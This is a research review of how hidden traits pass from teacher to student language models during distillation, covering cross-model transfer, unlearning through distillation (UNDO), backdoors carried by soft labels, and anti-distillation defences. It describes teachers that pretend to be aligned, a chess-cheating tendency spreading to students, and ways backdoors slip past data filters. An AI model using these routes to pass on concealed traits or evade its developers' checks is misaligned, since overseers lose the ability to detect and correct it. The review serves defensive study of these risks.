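Two base models can differ in their random weights before pretraining, the order of their training text, the text itself, their size and their architecture. Tang and colleagues varied these properties to find which ones a teacher and student must share. They used versions of Pythia-160M, the larger Pythia-410M, and billion-parameter OLMo models trained on three different collections of text.

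"Initialization" in their work means the random weights before pretraining. Two models with the same initialization can have very different weights by the end of pretraining. Only students built on the teacher's base model start distillation from the weights the theorem assumes.

In the hard-label experiments, teachers learned a favourite animal from 50 sentences such as "My favorite animal is the", each completed with the animal's name. The teachers then generated number lists, and each student trained on 10,000 of them. Tang and colleagues measured the probability that the student assigned to the animal's name at the end of new sentences of this kind, then subtracted the result for a matched control student. For most pairs of base models, they used ten teachers and 30 to 56 combinations of student training settings.

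If a trait transfers in only a minority of settings, an average over all of them can miss it. But the top score among thousands of students is weak evidence, since a few will score high by luck. Tang and colleagues therefore used an exceedance test. For each pair of base models and each animal, they found the highest-scoring control student and counted how many students of biased teachers beat it. To estimate how many would do so by chance, they repeated the count 20,000 times, each time randomly picking one run from each group with the same settings to count as the control.

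If nothing transfers, about ten of 300 students should beat the best of 30 controls, since 300/31 is 9.7. For Pythia models that differed in both initialization and data order, 95% of the shuffles produced no more than 586 students that beat the best control. The real count was 5,010 out of 26,879.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain of those students (points) | Largest gain (points) |
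|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo-1B** | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Same initialization, different text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Different initialization, same text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
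| Both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Across sizes and families** | | | |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every row shows more transfer than chance can explain, so none of these shared properties is necessary for transfer. Where cross-model transfer of a preference for dogs was large enough to examine, no other animal's probability rose by more than 0.1 points, so the effect is not just a general shift towards animals.

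Using a different base model removed most of the effect. The medians overstate what a typical student inherited because they exclude every student that did no better than the controls, which was four in five when both initialization and data order differed. The untrained Pythia-160M models gave these animals a probability of only 0.1% to 1.2%, so a gain of 0.8 points is larger than it sounds. However, one student gained 61.1 points, more than most students that shared their teacher's base.

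The amount of protection depended on the animal. Among students that beat the controls, changing both properties cut the median gain to about a ninth for dogs (from 49.0 points to 5.6) and to less than a fiftieth for pigs (from 22.8 to 0.4). A developer who had tested only pigs would have greatly overestimated the protection for dogs.

It is also unclear which difference between the teacher and student models prevents transfer. Pythia models that shared an initialization passed on more of a preference than those that didn't, but sharing an initialization had no detectable effect in OLMo. Sharing only the data order did not clearly increase transfer compared with sharing neither the data order nor the initialization.

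### Models that were not what their names suggested

The Pythia family includes three released "weight-seed" models, which were supposed to differ from Pythia-160M only in their initial random weights. Tang and colleagues found that each had its own random weights at step 0, but by step 1 its weights were exact copies of the original model's.

To check that the finished models descended from the copies, the researchers looked at rows of the embedding matrix that belong to no real token. These rows get no training signal and only shrink, so their direction shows where they came from. In all three models, the final rows pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the copied ones. Anyone using these models to test a different initialization would have been testing the same one, so Tang and colleagues had to pretrain two replacements themselves.

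The mislabelled models shared initialization and data order with the original, and differed mainly because the optimizer had kept a trace of the discarded weights. Yet transfer between them and the original was much weaker than transfer within the original model. The researchers also retrained Pythia-160M with the same seed and the same version of the training code, but on different hardware. Transfer between this copy and the original was only about as strong as transfer between models trained on their text in different orders. Small numerical differences had evidently accumulated over 143,000 training steps.

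Trait transfer depends on how similar the two base models' final weights are, and the training recipe is a poor guide to that. Repeating a pretraining run may give some protection even if the developer deliberately changes nothing. Two models with different names may also share a checkpoint, and outsiders usually have to guess whether closed models do.

### When the student learns from probabilities

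Using a different base model gave much less protection in on-policy distillation, where the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues tested a preference for bears in 30 pairs of different models, including Pythia models of several sizes, Pythia with an OLMo model from AMD, and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. The preference transferred in 26 of the 30 pairs, where transfer meant an average gain of at least two percentage points and a confidence interval above zero.

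The advantage of a shared base also disappeared. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student picked up more from the other model's teacher than from a teacher built on its own base. In five of those 13, the more effective teacher had the weaker preference for bears. Tang and colleagues also distilled ten versions of Pythia-160M into one another in all 100 combinations, for bears and for lions. Every student had a stronger preference than its control, and students gained no more from a teacher with their own base than from one with a different base.

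All four failures involved Pythia-160M learning from a model with at least a billion parameters. Developers normally distil large models into small ones, but these failures offer little reassurance because Pythia-160M is tiny by current standards and the preference did pass from larger models to Pythia-410M.

The most likely explanation is that the student learns the teacher's probability for the word "bear", which means the same thing in any model. Removing animal names from the loss stopped nearly all transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, but some remained when the teacher and student were both built on Pythia-160M. Most transfer between different bases in this setting therefore seems to be fairly direct teaching about bears. Transfer that doesn't use animal names still appears to depend on a shared base.

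This route requires the teacher and student to have compatible vocabularies, because the teacher identifies the student's tokens by their ID numbers when scoring them. Token 5,000, for example, has to be the same piece of text for both models. Tang and colleagues chose pairs of models whose tokenizers mostly agree and discarded the few entries that didn't match.

### Output layers that grow alike

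Madl repeated the favourite-word experiment with students built on other base models and found an even clearer failure. The first test used two Pythia-410M models, one of which was trained separately on a deduplicated version of the text. Across eight combinations of teacher strength and training method, students that shared the teacher's base never showed more transfer than students built on the other base.

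A second student was built on RedPajama-INCITE-3B, which was pretrained independently with different data, random seed, architecture and size, and shared only its tokenizer with the Pythia teacher. Its probability of saying the favoured word averaged 0.58 over twelve words, compared with 0.53 for a student that shared the teacher's base. The 0.53 comes from one representative run, and other runs ranged from 0.49 to 0.57, so this doesn't show that a different base strengthens transfer. The trait also reached a student built on RWKV-4, which has a recurrent design and no attention layers.

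Madl's explanation is that independently trained models develop similar output layers. The neighbours of "seven" in the unembedding, such as "eight" and "nine", carry the preference for it. These words appear in much the same contexts as "seven" in almost any large collection of English text, so any model that predicts text well is likely to place them close to "seven".

To measure the similarity, Madl listed each word's 40 nearest neighbours in two models and divided the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct words on the two lists. The average was 0.66 for the two Pythia models and 0.68 for Pythia and RedPajama. At 0.66, the two lists share about 32 of their 40 neighbours. Randomly chosen tokens had almost none in common. The shared neighbours were also the ones closest to the favoured word, and these should matter most for transfer.

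An experiment supports this account. Madl edited the favoured word's row in the RedPajama student's output layer to remove what it shared with its neighbours. Transfer fell to zero for all four words tested, while a random edit of the same size had no effect.

The output layers of the Pythia teacher and a Qwen2.5-3B student were related even though the models use different tokenizers. Madl used tokens spelled identically in both vocabularies to build a map from the teacher's output layer to the student's, and about 40% of the usual transfer occurred. The map had to be built deliberately, so the result shows that the two layers are similar, but not that a trait would pass between them by accident.

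This explanation works best for traits with close associations in ordinary language. "Seven" and "eight" are closely associated in every English-language model. The link between a preference for cats and an arbitrary three-digit number is presumably more accidental, so two pretraining runs are less likely to produce the same one. That would explain why favourite words transferred between base models at full strength, while number lists usually transmitted little. It would also mean that transfer between models through number lists roughly indicates how much of the signal is common to different models, such as shared associations between certain numbers and certain animals.

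### Ordinary text and a skill that did not cross

Ordinary sentences can carry much more meaning than number lists. Draganov and colleagues passed preferences between model families through filtered text, while students trained on clean text showed almost no sign of those preferences. Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) found effects in existing text data, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports that these effects also occur in different student models.

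These results may involve a different process from the owl experiment. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work which found subtle traces of the preference in the text from the Draganov experiments, traces that people and language models can often spot. If meaning carries the trait, any competent student can learn it, almost regardless of its base model. This distinction does little to reduce the risk for developers, because the text had already passed strict filters and most distillation data consists of sentences rather than numbers.

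Yet ordinary text doesn't carry every trait between base models. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.6 teacher to count letters, for example, how many times "e" occurs in a list of words. The teacher then answered 11,000 unrelated instructions, and the researchers removed anything to do with counting letters or spelling. The table shows how accurately students counted letters after training on answers from this teacher or from an ordinary Qwen3.6 model.

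| Student's base model | Before training | Ordinary model's answers | Letter-counting teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 (same as the teacher) | 27.3% | 26.6% | 44.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano (different) | 9.8% | 9.3% | 9.5% |

The Qwen student scored 17.5 points higher than its control, and the Nemotron student scored 0.2 points higher than its own. Training the Nemotron model directly on letter-counting examples raised its accuracy to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill. With 3,300 test questions, random error in the difference between the two Nemotron scores is about 0.7 points, so the test could have missed a one-point gain but would have detected a five-point gain.

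This is the best recent evidence that a different base can still block hidden transfer, but it covers only one skill, tested in one direction between two models. Dubiński and colleagues found that more worrying tendencies can pass through number lists when the teacher and student share a base. In one test, students of a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. Their cross-model test used letter counting, so it doesn't show whether a different base would have stopped the cheating.

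### Strong teachers and receptive students

Transfer between different base models is often stronger in one direction than the other. In Tang and colleagues' hard-label tests, one retrained copy of Pythia-160M passed a preference for dogs strongly to two other versions but acquired little from either. A base model's ability to pass on traits seems to be separate from its ability to acquire them.

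The researchers examined this by distilling between checkpoints saved at different points in a single pretraining run. They found that transfer from teacher checkpoint t to student checkpoint s was close to a simple product:

$$M_{ts} \approx a_t\, b_s$$

Here $a_t$ is how well the teacher transmits the preference and $b_s$ is how readily the student acquires it. In an invented example, a teacher with $a_t = 0.8$ should transfer 40 points to a student with $b_s = 50$ but only 8 points to a student with $b_s = 10$. The product explained 85–97% of the variation across 13 sets of Pythia checkpoints. Adding a bonus for checkpoints close together in training raised this to 95–98%. The formula with the bonus also fitted three of four OLMo runs well.

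Testing a teacher on its own base can therefore give false reassurance. If little transfers, the teacher may be harmless, or its base may be a poor learner of traits, in which case a more receptive student could still pick up the preference. Tang and colleagues also tried to predict how 102 teachers would affect six closely related models. Once they accounted for the strength of a teacher's preference, how much of it had transferred to the teacher's own base explained at most 3.4 percentage points more of the variation.

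Choosing a base model with a low $b_s$ may not be practical, because the clearest examples of unreceptive students had barely begun pretraining and would be of little use for other purposes. In the on-policy experiments, Pythia checkpoints from step 2,000 out of 143,000 acquired almost nothing from later teachers, although they could already pass on a preference as teachers themselves.

### When a different base protects

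The protection from changing the base model depends most on the form of the training signal. Changing the base usually removes most of an animal preference when the student trains on sampled number lists, but it may remove none when the student trains on the teacher's probabilities (soft labels) and shares its vocabulary. A developer who changes the base for safety should be wary of soft labels, or choose a student with a different tokenizer so that the teacher's probabilities can't be used directly. Only the first precaution has much evidence behind it, because many of the cross-model tests with hard labels (sampled outputs) also used models with similar tokenizers, and nobody has isolated the tokenizer's effect on the results.

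The kind of trait also matters. Favourite words and attitudes that leave traces in ordinary language can cross between bases, but the letter-counting skill did not. Madl's account suggests that sycophancy, a more serious problem than a favourite word, should be harder to pass on because it depends mostly on a model's inner layers, which don't converge as the output layers do. This is a prediction from the mechanism, and Madl describes sycophancy's dependence on the starting weights as only partial.

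Longer training can weaken the protection. In Pythia students that shared the teacher's base, transfer peaked after three to ten passes over the number lists and then declined. Average transfer to students with a different base was still rising after 20 passes. In two of 72 comparisons, a student with a different base overtook one with the same base between the tenth and twentieth pass, too late for a five-pass test to detect.

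The strongest cross-model results in Pythia often came from students trained for so long that their general language ability had declined. A developer would probably have stopped earlier, but transfer was already detectable in much shorter runs. In OLMo, cross-model transfer peaked after about four and a half passes through the training data, and the training barely affected the model's language ability. Stopping early therefore helps, but it doesn't guarantee that using a different base model will prevent transfer.

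### What changing the base costs

Unlike noise or truncation, using a different base model leaves the teacher's outputs unchanged, so the student can still learn from their overt content. The main drawback is that the new base model may be worse at the task.

As a rough example, direct training in the letter-counting experiment raised the Nemotron model's accuracy by 71 points, from 9.8% to 80.9%, and Qwen3.6's by 70 points, to 97.6%. The two models improved about equally, but Nemotron finished 17 points lower because it started about that far behind. The training runs may not have been exactly comparable, and letter counting is a narrow skill, so the gap could be much smaller or larger elsewhere.

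A different base that blocks the hidden transfer of bad traits could also block useful transfer. The Qwen student's 17.5-point improvement came from answers unrelated to letters. A developer distilling a capable teacher might be getting many such improvements without knowing it.

Choosing a base with a different tokenizer has a further drawback, because the student can't train directly on the teacher's probabilities and has to learn from sampled text instead. A suitable base also has to exist. A company that distils its own models would need to pretrain a second base model, which is affordable at the size of Pythia-160M but not for frontier models. It could use a public model instead, but that model may be weaker and will have traits that the company did not choose.

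No single experiment seems to have measured both sides of the trade-off. A fair test would build one student on the teacher's base and another on a different base, train both on the same mathematical solutions from a biased teacher, and compare how strongly each acquires the trait and how much each improves at mathematics. It should also include several bases, since Tang and colleagues' results show how much the answer can depend on the choice of base.

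## Distilling into random or partly randomized weights

A student built on a different base model can already process and generate text, and the teacher's data only fine-tunes it. A student with newly drawn random weights has to learn everything, including language, from the teacher's outputs or from other data. If it is trained on human text first and on the teacher's outputs later, it is just another base model by the time it reaches the teacher's data. Random initialization is therefore a new case only when the student learns from the teacher from the start.

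The shared-initialization theorem doesn't cover a student that starts from random weights, and those weights contain no existing links between owls and numbers. But such a student needs far more of the teacher's output than a pretrained one does, which gives a trait more chances to transfer. The main evidence that a random start helps comes from research on unlearning, where the goal is to make a trained model lose an ability.

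### Abilities that stay behind

Most unlearning methods fine-tune a model until it does badly at the unwanted task. A little more fine-tuning usually brings the ability back, which suggests that it was hidden rather than removed. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a hidden ability would survive distillation into random weights.

In the first of two tasks, they trained a 100-million-parameter model on two billion tokens, half English and half Korean, then tried to remove its Korean. In the second, they trained a 300-million-parameter model on English text and the four operations of arithmetic, then tried to remove multiplication and division. For each task, they also trained a comparison model from scratch on data with the unwanted material filtered out.

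In the first experiment, the filtered model was the teacher. One student was the original model, which still had the ability the teacher lacked, and the other started from random weights. Both learned to match the teacher's probabilities almost perfectly. The researchers then tried to restore the missing ability with 500 steps of training on Korean or on multiplication and division. They repeated this at ten learning rates and took the best result at each point in training. The original model relearned quickly, while the student that started from random weights was about as slow as the filtered model. The two students had behaved almost identically before this retraining, so the difference must have come from what remained in their weights.

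Because a developer who already had a filtered model wouldn't need any of this, the second experiment started from the original model, suppressed the ability with a standard unlearning method, and distilled the result into a random student of the same architecture. One of the three methods tested, MaxEnt, trains the model to be as uncertain as possible on unwanted material. It raised the prediction loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, close to the 12.5 of a uniform guess over Gemma's 256,000 tokens, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. In arithmetic, accuracy on multiplication and division fell from 87% to 1%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%.

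With all three methods, the distilled students relearned more slowly than their suppressed teachers, and some were nearly as slow as the filtered model. RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activations on unwanted material, gave the weakest result. It had left the arithmetic teacher with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, and the student relearned both fairly easily. Even the filtered arithmetic model resisted only partly, reaching about 50% under the attack, according to a reply by one of the researchers under their LessWrong post, also titled *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*.

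### UNDO, a cheaper partial restart

Training a randomly initialized student takes about as much compute as pretraining, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights instead of discarding them. They call the method UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs.

1. Suppress the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method. The result is the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher, shrink the copy's weights and add random noise to them. The damaged copy is the student.
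3. Distil the teacher into the student until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted task, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once.

The second step replaces the suppressed weights θ with

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where N is a fresh set of random starting weights. The mixing coefficient α runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which keeps nothing of the old model. The noise scale β sets the size of the random part. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a random draw of 0.20 give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. Nearly all of the damage in this example comes from shrinking. That fits the experiments, in which α largely determined both the robustness and the cost, β mattered much less, and shrinking without any noise (β = 0) could work too.

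Lee and colleagues scored a student's robustness on a scale where 0% means it relearns as well as the merely suppressed model and 100% means it relearns only as well as the filtered one. If an attack brought the suppressed model to 80% accuracy and the filtered model to 50%, a student that reached 65% would score 50%. In the language task, robustness rose roughly in line with the computation spent, and even α = 0.2 made a visible difference. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the filtered model with 60–80% as many training steps.

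A commenter on the LessWrong post had hoped for near-perfect robustness with 1% of the pretraining compute, and pointed out that even 50% robustness took about 30%. One of the researchers replied that the percentages shouldn't be taken as exact. Full distillation had needed about as much compute as training the filtered model, which surprised the researchers too. They suspected that they had trained their original models too briefly, in which case distillation could take relatively less compute for a properly trained model.

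UNDO did less well on a real model. The researchers used it to remove knowledge useful for biological and cyber weapons from Gemma-2-2B, which Google had trained on two trillion tokens. Their budget limited the repair to 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the original training data. The table shows the model's score after the repair on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question.

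| α | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% (chance) |

They settled on 0.25, which made the dangerous knowledge harder to restore. But other unlearning methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general performance, so UNDO no longer had the clear lead it had in the small models.

### Is the damage necessary?

The paper's first author later drew a stronger conclusion in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, arguing that an ability is spread across weights that also do other work. Removing it robustly therefore means rebuilding much of the network, and no clever algorithm will do that with little computation. On this view, robust removal requires damaging the network, but damage doesn't guarantee that the ability is removed.

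*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. In 50 unlearning runs, a fine-tuning attack could not restore what the model had unlearned before its loss on ordinary text rose by 0.1%, but it could usually restore what the model unlearned after that point. This would mean that damaging the model makes unlearning more fragile, not more robust. The disagreement isn't settled, but *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that some recovery was still possible after CIR alone, and that adding a second technique reduced it substantially.

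Suppressing an ability without reinitializing the weights may look better in small experiments than it would in a large model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared RMU with training on data from which the unwanted tokens had been removed. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed one-thirteenth as many tokens to regain the ability, and the gap grew with model size.

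All of these methods need examples of what to remove. Lee and colleagues needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, but a developer who doesn't know that the teacher loves owls can't label any. Without the first step, UNDO would start the student from a shrunken copy of the weights of a teacher that still has the trait, then repair the student by training it to match that teacher.

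### Would a hidden trait stay behind too?

*Bitter Lessons* extends the unlearning result to hidden traits. It argues that if a teacher only pretends to be aligned, a freshly initialized student should learn what the teacher pretends to be, because hidden traits don't transfer without a shared initialization. Tang and colleagues have since found transfer between models with different initializations, so this reason no longer holds in general.

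The unlearning experiments also tested something different from hidden trait transfer. The suppressed teacher's outputs on Korean text were close to uniform, so a student could learn almost no Korean from them. A teacher's preference for owls must shift its outputs, because otherwise no student could acquire it. A randomly initialized student trained to match those outputs closely enough will also match the shift.

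The LessWrong post describes two cases in which something like this seems to have happened. In the first, the researchers suppressed a small teacher's ability to tell stories involving trees and distilled its probabilities into a small student. The student easily relearned the ability, which they say would not have happened if they had filtered the training data instead. In the second, a preliminary experiment, they left the teacher unchanged and removed the unwanted material from the distillation data, but the student still did well on that material. When they repeated this experiment with English and Korean text, which have little in common, the filtering worked.

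Their explanation resembles Tang and colleagues' finding about the word "bear". Suppose a company has data centres in two cities, and a developer deletes every sentence that mentions the first. In a harmless sentence about the second, the teacher gives both cities a high probability, and a student trained on those probabilities learns about both. Here the information leaks through related text, so this is weaker evidence about whether numbers can carry a preference for owls.

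Backdoors are a closer match to a hidden fault in a teacher. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) distilled ten image classifiers, each with a different backdoor, into students that started without one. None of the backdoors passed to students trained on 10,000 clean images of the kind the teacher was trained on. But developers don't always have such images, and three methods that use synthetic or unrelated ones instead each passed on between three and eight of the ten backdoors, with success rates above 90%. One of these methods used patches cut from a single unrelated picture with no trigger in it, so the teacher's soft labels alone must have carried the backdoor.

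So *Bitter Lessons* may be right about a fault that never affects the teacher's answers on the training data. That condition is hard to meet when the student is a language model with random starting weights, because it has to train on an enormous range of text, and the fault could affect the teacher's answers on some of it.

The most favourable evidence for fresh initialization comes from the digit classifier. Brockers and colleagues found that giving the student a new digit layer stops transfer, but giving it new hidden layers doesn't, and neither does replacing it with a convolutional network, a different design that shares only its output layers with the teacher. A wholly random student also has a new digit layer, so it should learn nothing about digits.

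This protection probably doesn't carry over to language models. The digit layer stays random because it gets no training. A randomly initialized language model has only one output layer and has to learn all of it from the teacher's text or probabilities, including the part that produces the word "owl". By the time the model can answer a question about its favourite animal, its output layer may well be compatible with the teacher's, especially since separately pretrained models tend to converge on similar output layers.

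Tang and colleagues' checkpoints suggest how soon a random student could lose its resistance. In on-policy distillation, the Pythia-160M checkpoint from step 2,000 of pretraining resisted a preference for bears, but the one from step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through, acquired it. With number lists, students became able to acquire a preference much later in pretraining, and often quite suddenly. These students had learned from ordinary text, and a student that learned from a biased teacher might develop differently. Still, a random student's resistance seems to be temporary, lasting only until it has learned enough of the language.

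A student with random weights would then train for a very long time and might see millions of passages. In the same on-policy setting, a few hundred distinct passages, each used many times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) likewise reports that a trait can become easier to detect in a student as the amount of filtered, off-task data grows, although its students were pretrained.

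When distilling into random or partly randomized weights, sampled text may be safer than the teacher's probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to reproduce a numerical mapping defined by a small neural network, then distilled it on unrelated word sequences. The teacher had an average error of 1.05. A student trained on its probabilities had an error of 3.73, while one trained on sampled tokens had an error of 5.88, which is worse than always guessing the mean. Both students shared the teacher's base model, so this is only a hint about students with random weights. Unfortunately, a student with everything to learn would also benefit most from probabilities.

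Lee and colleagues measured abilities, and the language-model experiments on owls, bears and sycophancy all used pretrained students, so neither tested whether hidden traits transfer to a language model with random initial weights. A direct test would train one random student on filtered general text from an owl-loving teacher and another on text from a neutral teacher, then compare both with pretrained students given the same text. The number lists from the owl experiment wouldn't work here, because a random student trained only on them would never learn the word "owl". The test would be feasible with models the size of Lee and colleagues', which took two to three days to pretrain on one to four graphics processors.

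### What a fresh start costs

As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and running it takes about two. Distillation on a teacher's probabilities requires running the teacher and training the student, so if they are the same size, it takes about eight operations per parameter per token. The table applies these figures to Gemma-2-2B, rounded to two billion parameters. The fine-tuning row assumes ten passes over 10,000 number lists of 100 tokens each, including prompts.

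| Training run | Tokens | Operations | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on number lists | 10 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.0005% |
| UNDO repair as carried out (α = 0.25) | 300 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
| UNDO repair at α = 0.6 | 400–700 billion | 0.6–1.1 × 10²² | 27–47% |
| Pretraining | 2 trillion | 2.4 × 10²² | 100% |
| Random student, full distillation | 2 trillion | 3.2 × 10²² | 133% |

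The third row extrapolates from the small models, where α = 0.6 required about 20% of the pretraining corpus for arithmetic and 35% for language. Gemma might need a different share. The last row assumes that a random student needs as many tokens as ordinary pretraining, which was roughly true in Lee and colleagues' experiments but could be pessimistic. The 60–80% figure for UNDO's best results counts training steps but not the compute used to run the teacher. By the same arithmetic, including the teacher would bring the total to between 80% and 107% of the compute needed to train the filtered model.

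For someone who would otherwise fine-tune a public model, starting from random weights thus multiplies the computation by more than 200,000. It also requires a pretraining corpus, which outsiders seldom have, and the Gemma results show how badly a damaged model can turn out without enough data. A company that already trains its small models from random weights on a large model's probabilities needs almost no extra computation or data, but it already runs whatever risk of inheritance such training carries.

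## Anti-distillation methods

Anti-distillation methods aim to stop the useful learning that the other defences try to preserve. A company that sells access to a model wants its answers to help customers but teach little to a competitor who collects them as training data. A developer worried about inherited traits wants the student to learn as much mathematics as it can from the teacher without also acquiring the teacher's preference for owls.

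Anti-distillation methods still matter for hidden traits because providers have a commercial reason to use them. If these methods also weakened trait transfer, student models would get some protection as a by-product.

### Antidistillation sampling

Undirected noise harms customers and copiers alike. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, instead changed the teacher's choice of tokens in a direction calculated to harm a student. The provider doesn't know which model a copier will train, so it uses a stand-in, the proxy student, with weights θ_P. The teacher then samples token x with probability

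$$P(x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p(x) + \lambda\,\Delta(x)\right)$$

where p(x) is the teacher's ordinary probability, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. Δ(x) estimates how much a training step on x would raise the proxy's loss ℓ on some task, such as a set of maths problems:

$$\Delta(x) = \nabla \ell(\theta_P) \cdot \nabla \log p(x;\theta_P)$$

Computing a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow, but there is a shortcut. The gradient g = ∇ℓ(θ_P) points in the direction that makes the proxy worse at the task. The provider computes g once, makes a copy of the proxy shifted slightly in that direction, and compares the two models:

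$$\Delta(x) \approx \frac{\log p(x;\theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(x;\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

If the worsened copy of the proxy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token should make the proxy worse. Running each version once per position therefore gives Δ for the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the teacher is partway through a maths solution, τ is 1 and only three next tokens are possible. The figures are invented.

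| Next token | Ordinary probability | Δ | Probability at λ = 0.5 | Probability at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 70% | −1 | 43% | 16% |
| Wait | 29% | 1 | 49% | 50% |
| fiber | 1% | 4 | 8% | 34% |

At the weaker setting, the teacher often replaces a useful step with a plausible hesitation, while at the stronger setting a third of its choices are nonsense. In one real sample, a defended teacher with about 71% accuracy began its answer to a problem about a painter's sales by repeating "fiber", wrote that its main role was to provide XML-RPC requests, and then solved the problem correctly.

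In the main experiments, the teacher was a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the proxy was a Qwen model and the student was a Llama model. Distillation left the student less accurate than before, while the teacher still had an accuracy of 70%. The harm therefore carried over from the proxy to a student from another model family. Raising the sampling temperature harmed the student equally only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%. Savani and colleagues also tried shuffling the same changes among the tokens and flipping their signs at random. They call this a strong baseline, so part of the harm may come from the size of the disturbance rather than its direction.

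### DOGe and trace rewriting

Antidistillation sampling slows down every answer. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, avoided this by building the defence into the teacher. They retrained only its unembedding, for 100 steps, to keep predicting correct text while moving its probabilities away from those of a proxy student. For each token, the loss amounts to

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, m\, \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{proxy}})$$

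where KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The switch m is 1 for reasoning tokens and 0 for the final answer, so the pressure falls on the reasoning. The balance is delicate. Li and colleagues used λ = 0.00003, and at 0.0001 the accuracy of both teacher and student collapsed to nearly zero.

Trace rewriting edits the teacher model's reasoning after the model generates it, without changing the model itself. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) used a second model, gpt-oss-120b, to rewrite each trace so that it stayed correct and coherent but students learned less from it. In their best version, a language model repeatedly proposed new rewriting instructions, and the researchers scored each by how much it lowered the performance of proxy students.

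Other methods make narrower changes. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) deletes a few influential sentences from each trace, mostly planning and self-checking remarks. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) adds a steering vector to the teacher's activations to change its style, for example to use dense jargon or make false starts and then correct them. It does this only for users whom a separate detector has flagged as copiers, so other users get normal answers.

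### What teacher and student each lose

The table shows the teacher's change in accuracy beside the student's. The DOGe rows cover a DeepSeek teacher with two students, a Llama model and a Gemma model, each with about a billion parameters. GSM8K and MATH are sets of maths problems, and ARC and CommonsenseQA test general reasoning.

| Method | Test | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | GSM8K | about −20% | about −40% |
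| DOGe | GSM8K | +1.5 points | −12.9 and −22.7 points |
| DOGe | MATH | +0.8 points | −20.8 and −20.4 points |
| DOGe | ARC | −2.4 points | −18.9 and −31.7 points |
| DOGe | CommonsenseQA | −0.1 points | −9.0 and −39.0 points |
| Trace rewriting | GSM8K | about +3% | to below 20% accuracy |
| Trace rewriting | MATH | about +22% | to below 20% accuracy |

The first row gives the summary in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) of settings at which the teacher keeps at least 70% accuracy. It would be hard to persuade customers to accept a drop of a fifth in the teacher's accuracy.

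The other rows look much better for the provider, but they have caveats. Li and colleagues describe their comparison student in one place as distilled from the undefended teacher and in another as the original pretrained model. If the second description is right, distillation itself may have caused part of the drop. In the rewriting experiments, the teacher improved because a much larger model corrected its mistakes. A provider defending its best model has no better model to make those corrections, and it would have to pay for a second model to process every answer.

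Accuracy also doesn't measure some of the harm to customers. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* that a defended teacher can reach the right answer through incoherent reasoning, with meaningless tokens or a sudden change of language. A score based on final answers counts this as a success, even though it would fail a customer who needs to follow the reasoning.

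### What counts as breaking a defence

Libon and colleagues argue that nobody can tell whether an anti-distillation defence works without first specifying what the copier can do. They specify how many queries the copier can make, how many different prompts it has, and what the provider's interface allows. Most earlier tests assumed a copier that asked each question once and trained on whatever answer it got.

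They repeated the original test of antidistillation sampling with 5,231 maths problems and changed these assumptions a little at a time. Deleting repeated passages from the collected text raised the student's accuracy above its undistilled level at every setting where the teacher's accuracy stayed at 70% or more. With twice as many queries as problems, the copier could ask again after wrong answers, and the student recovered almost all of its lost accuracy at the three weakest settings. Letting the copier supply the first word of each response added about five more percentage points.

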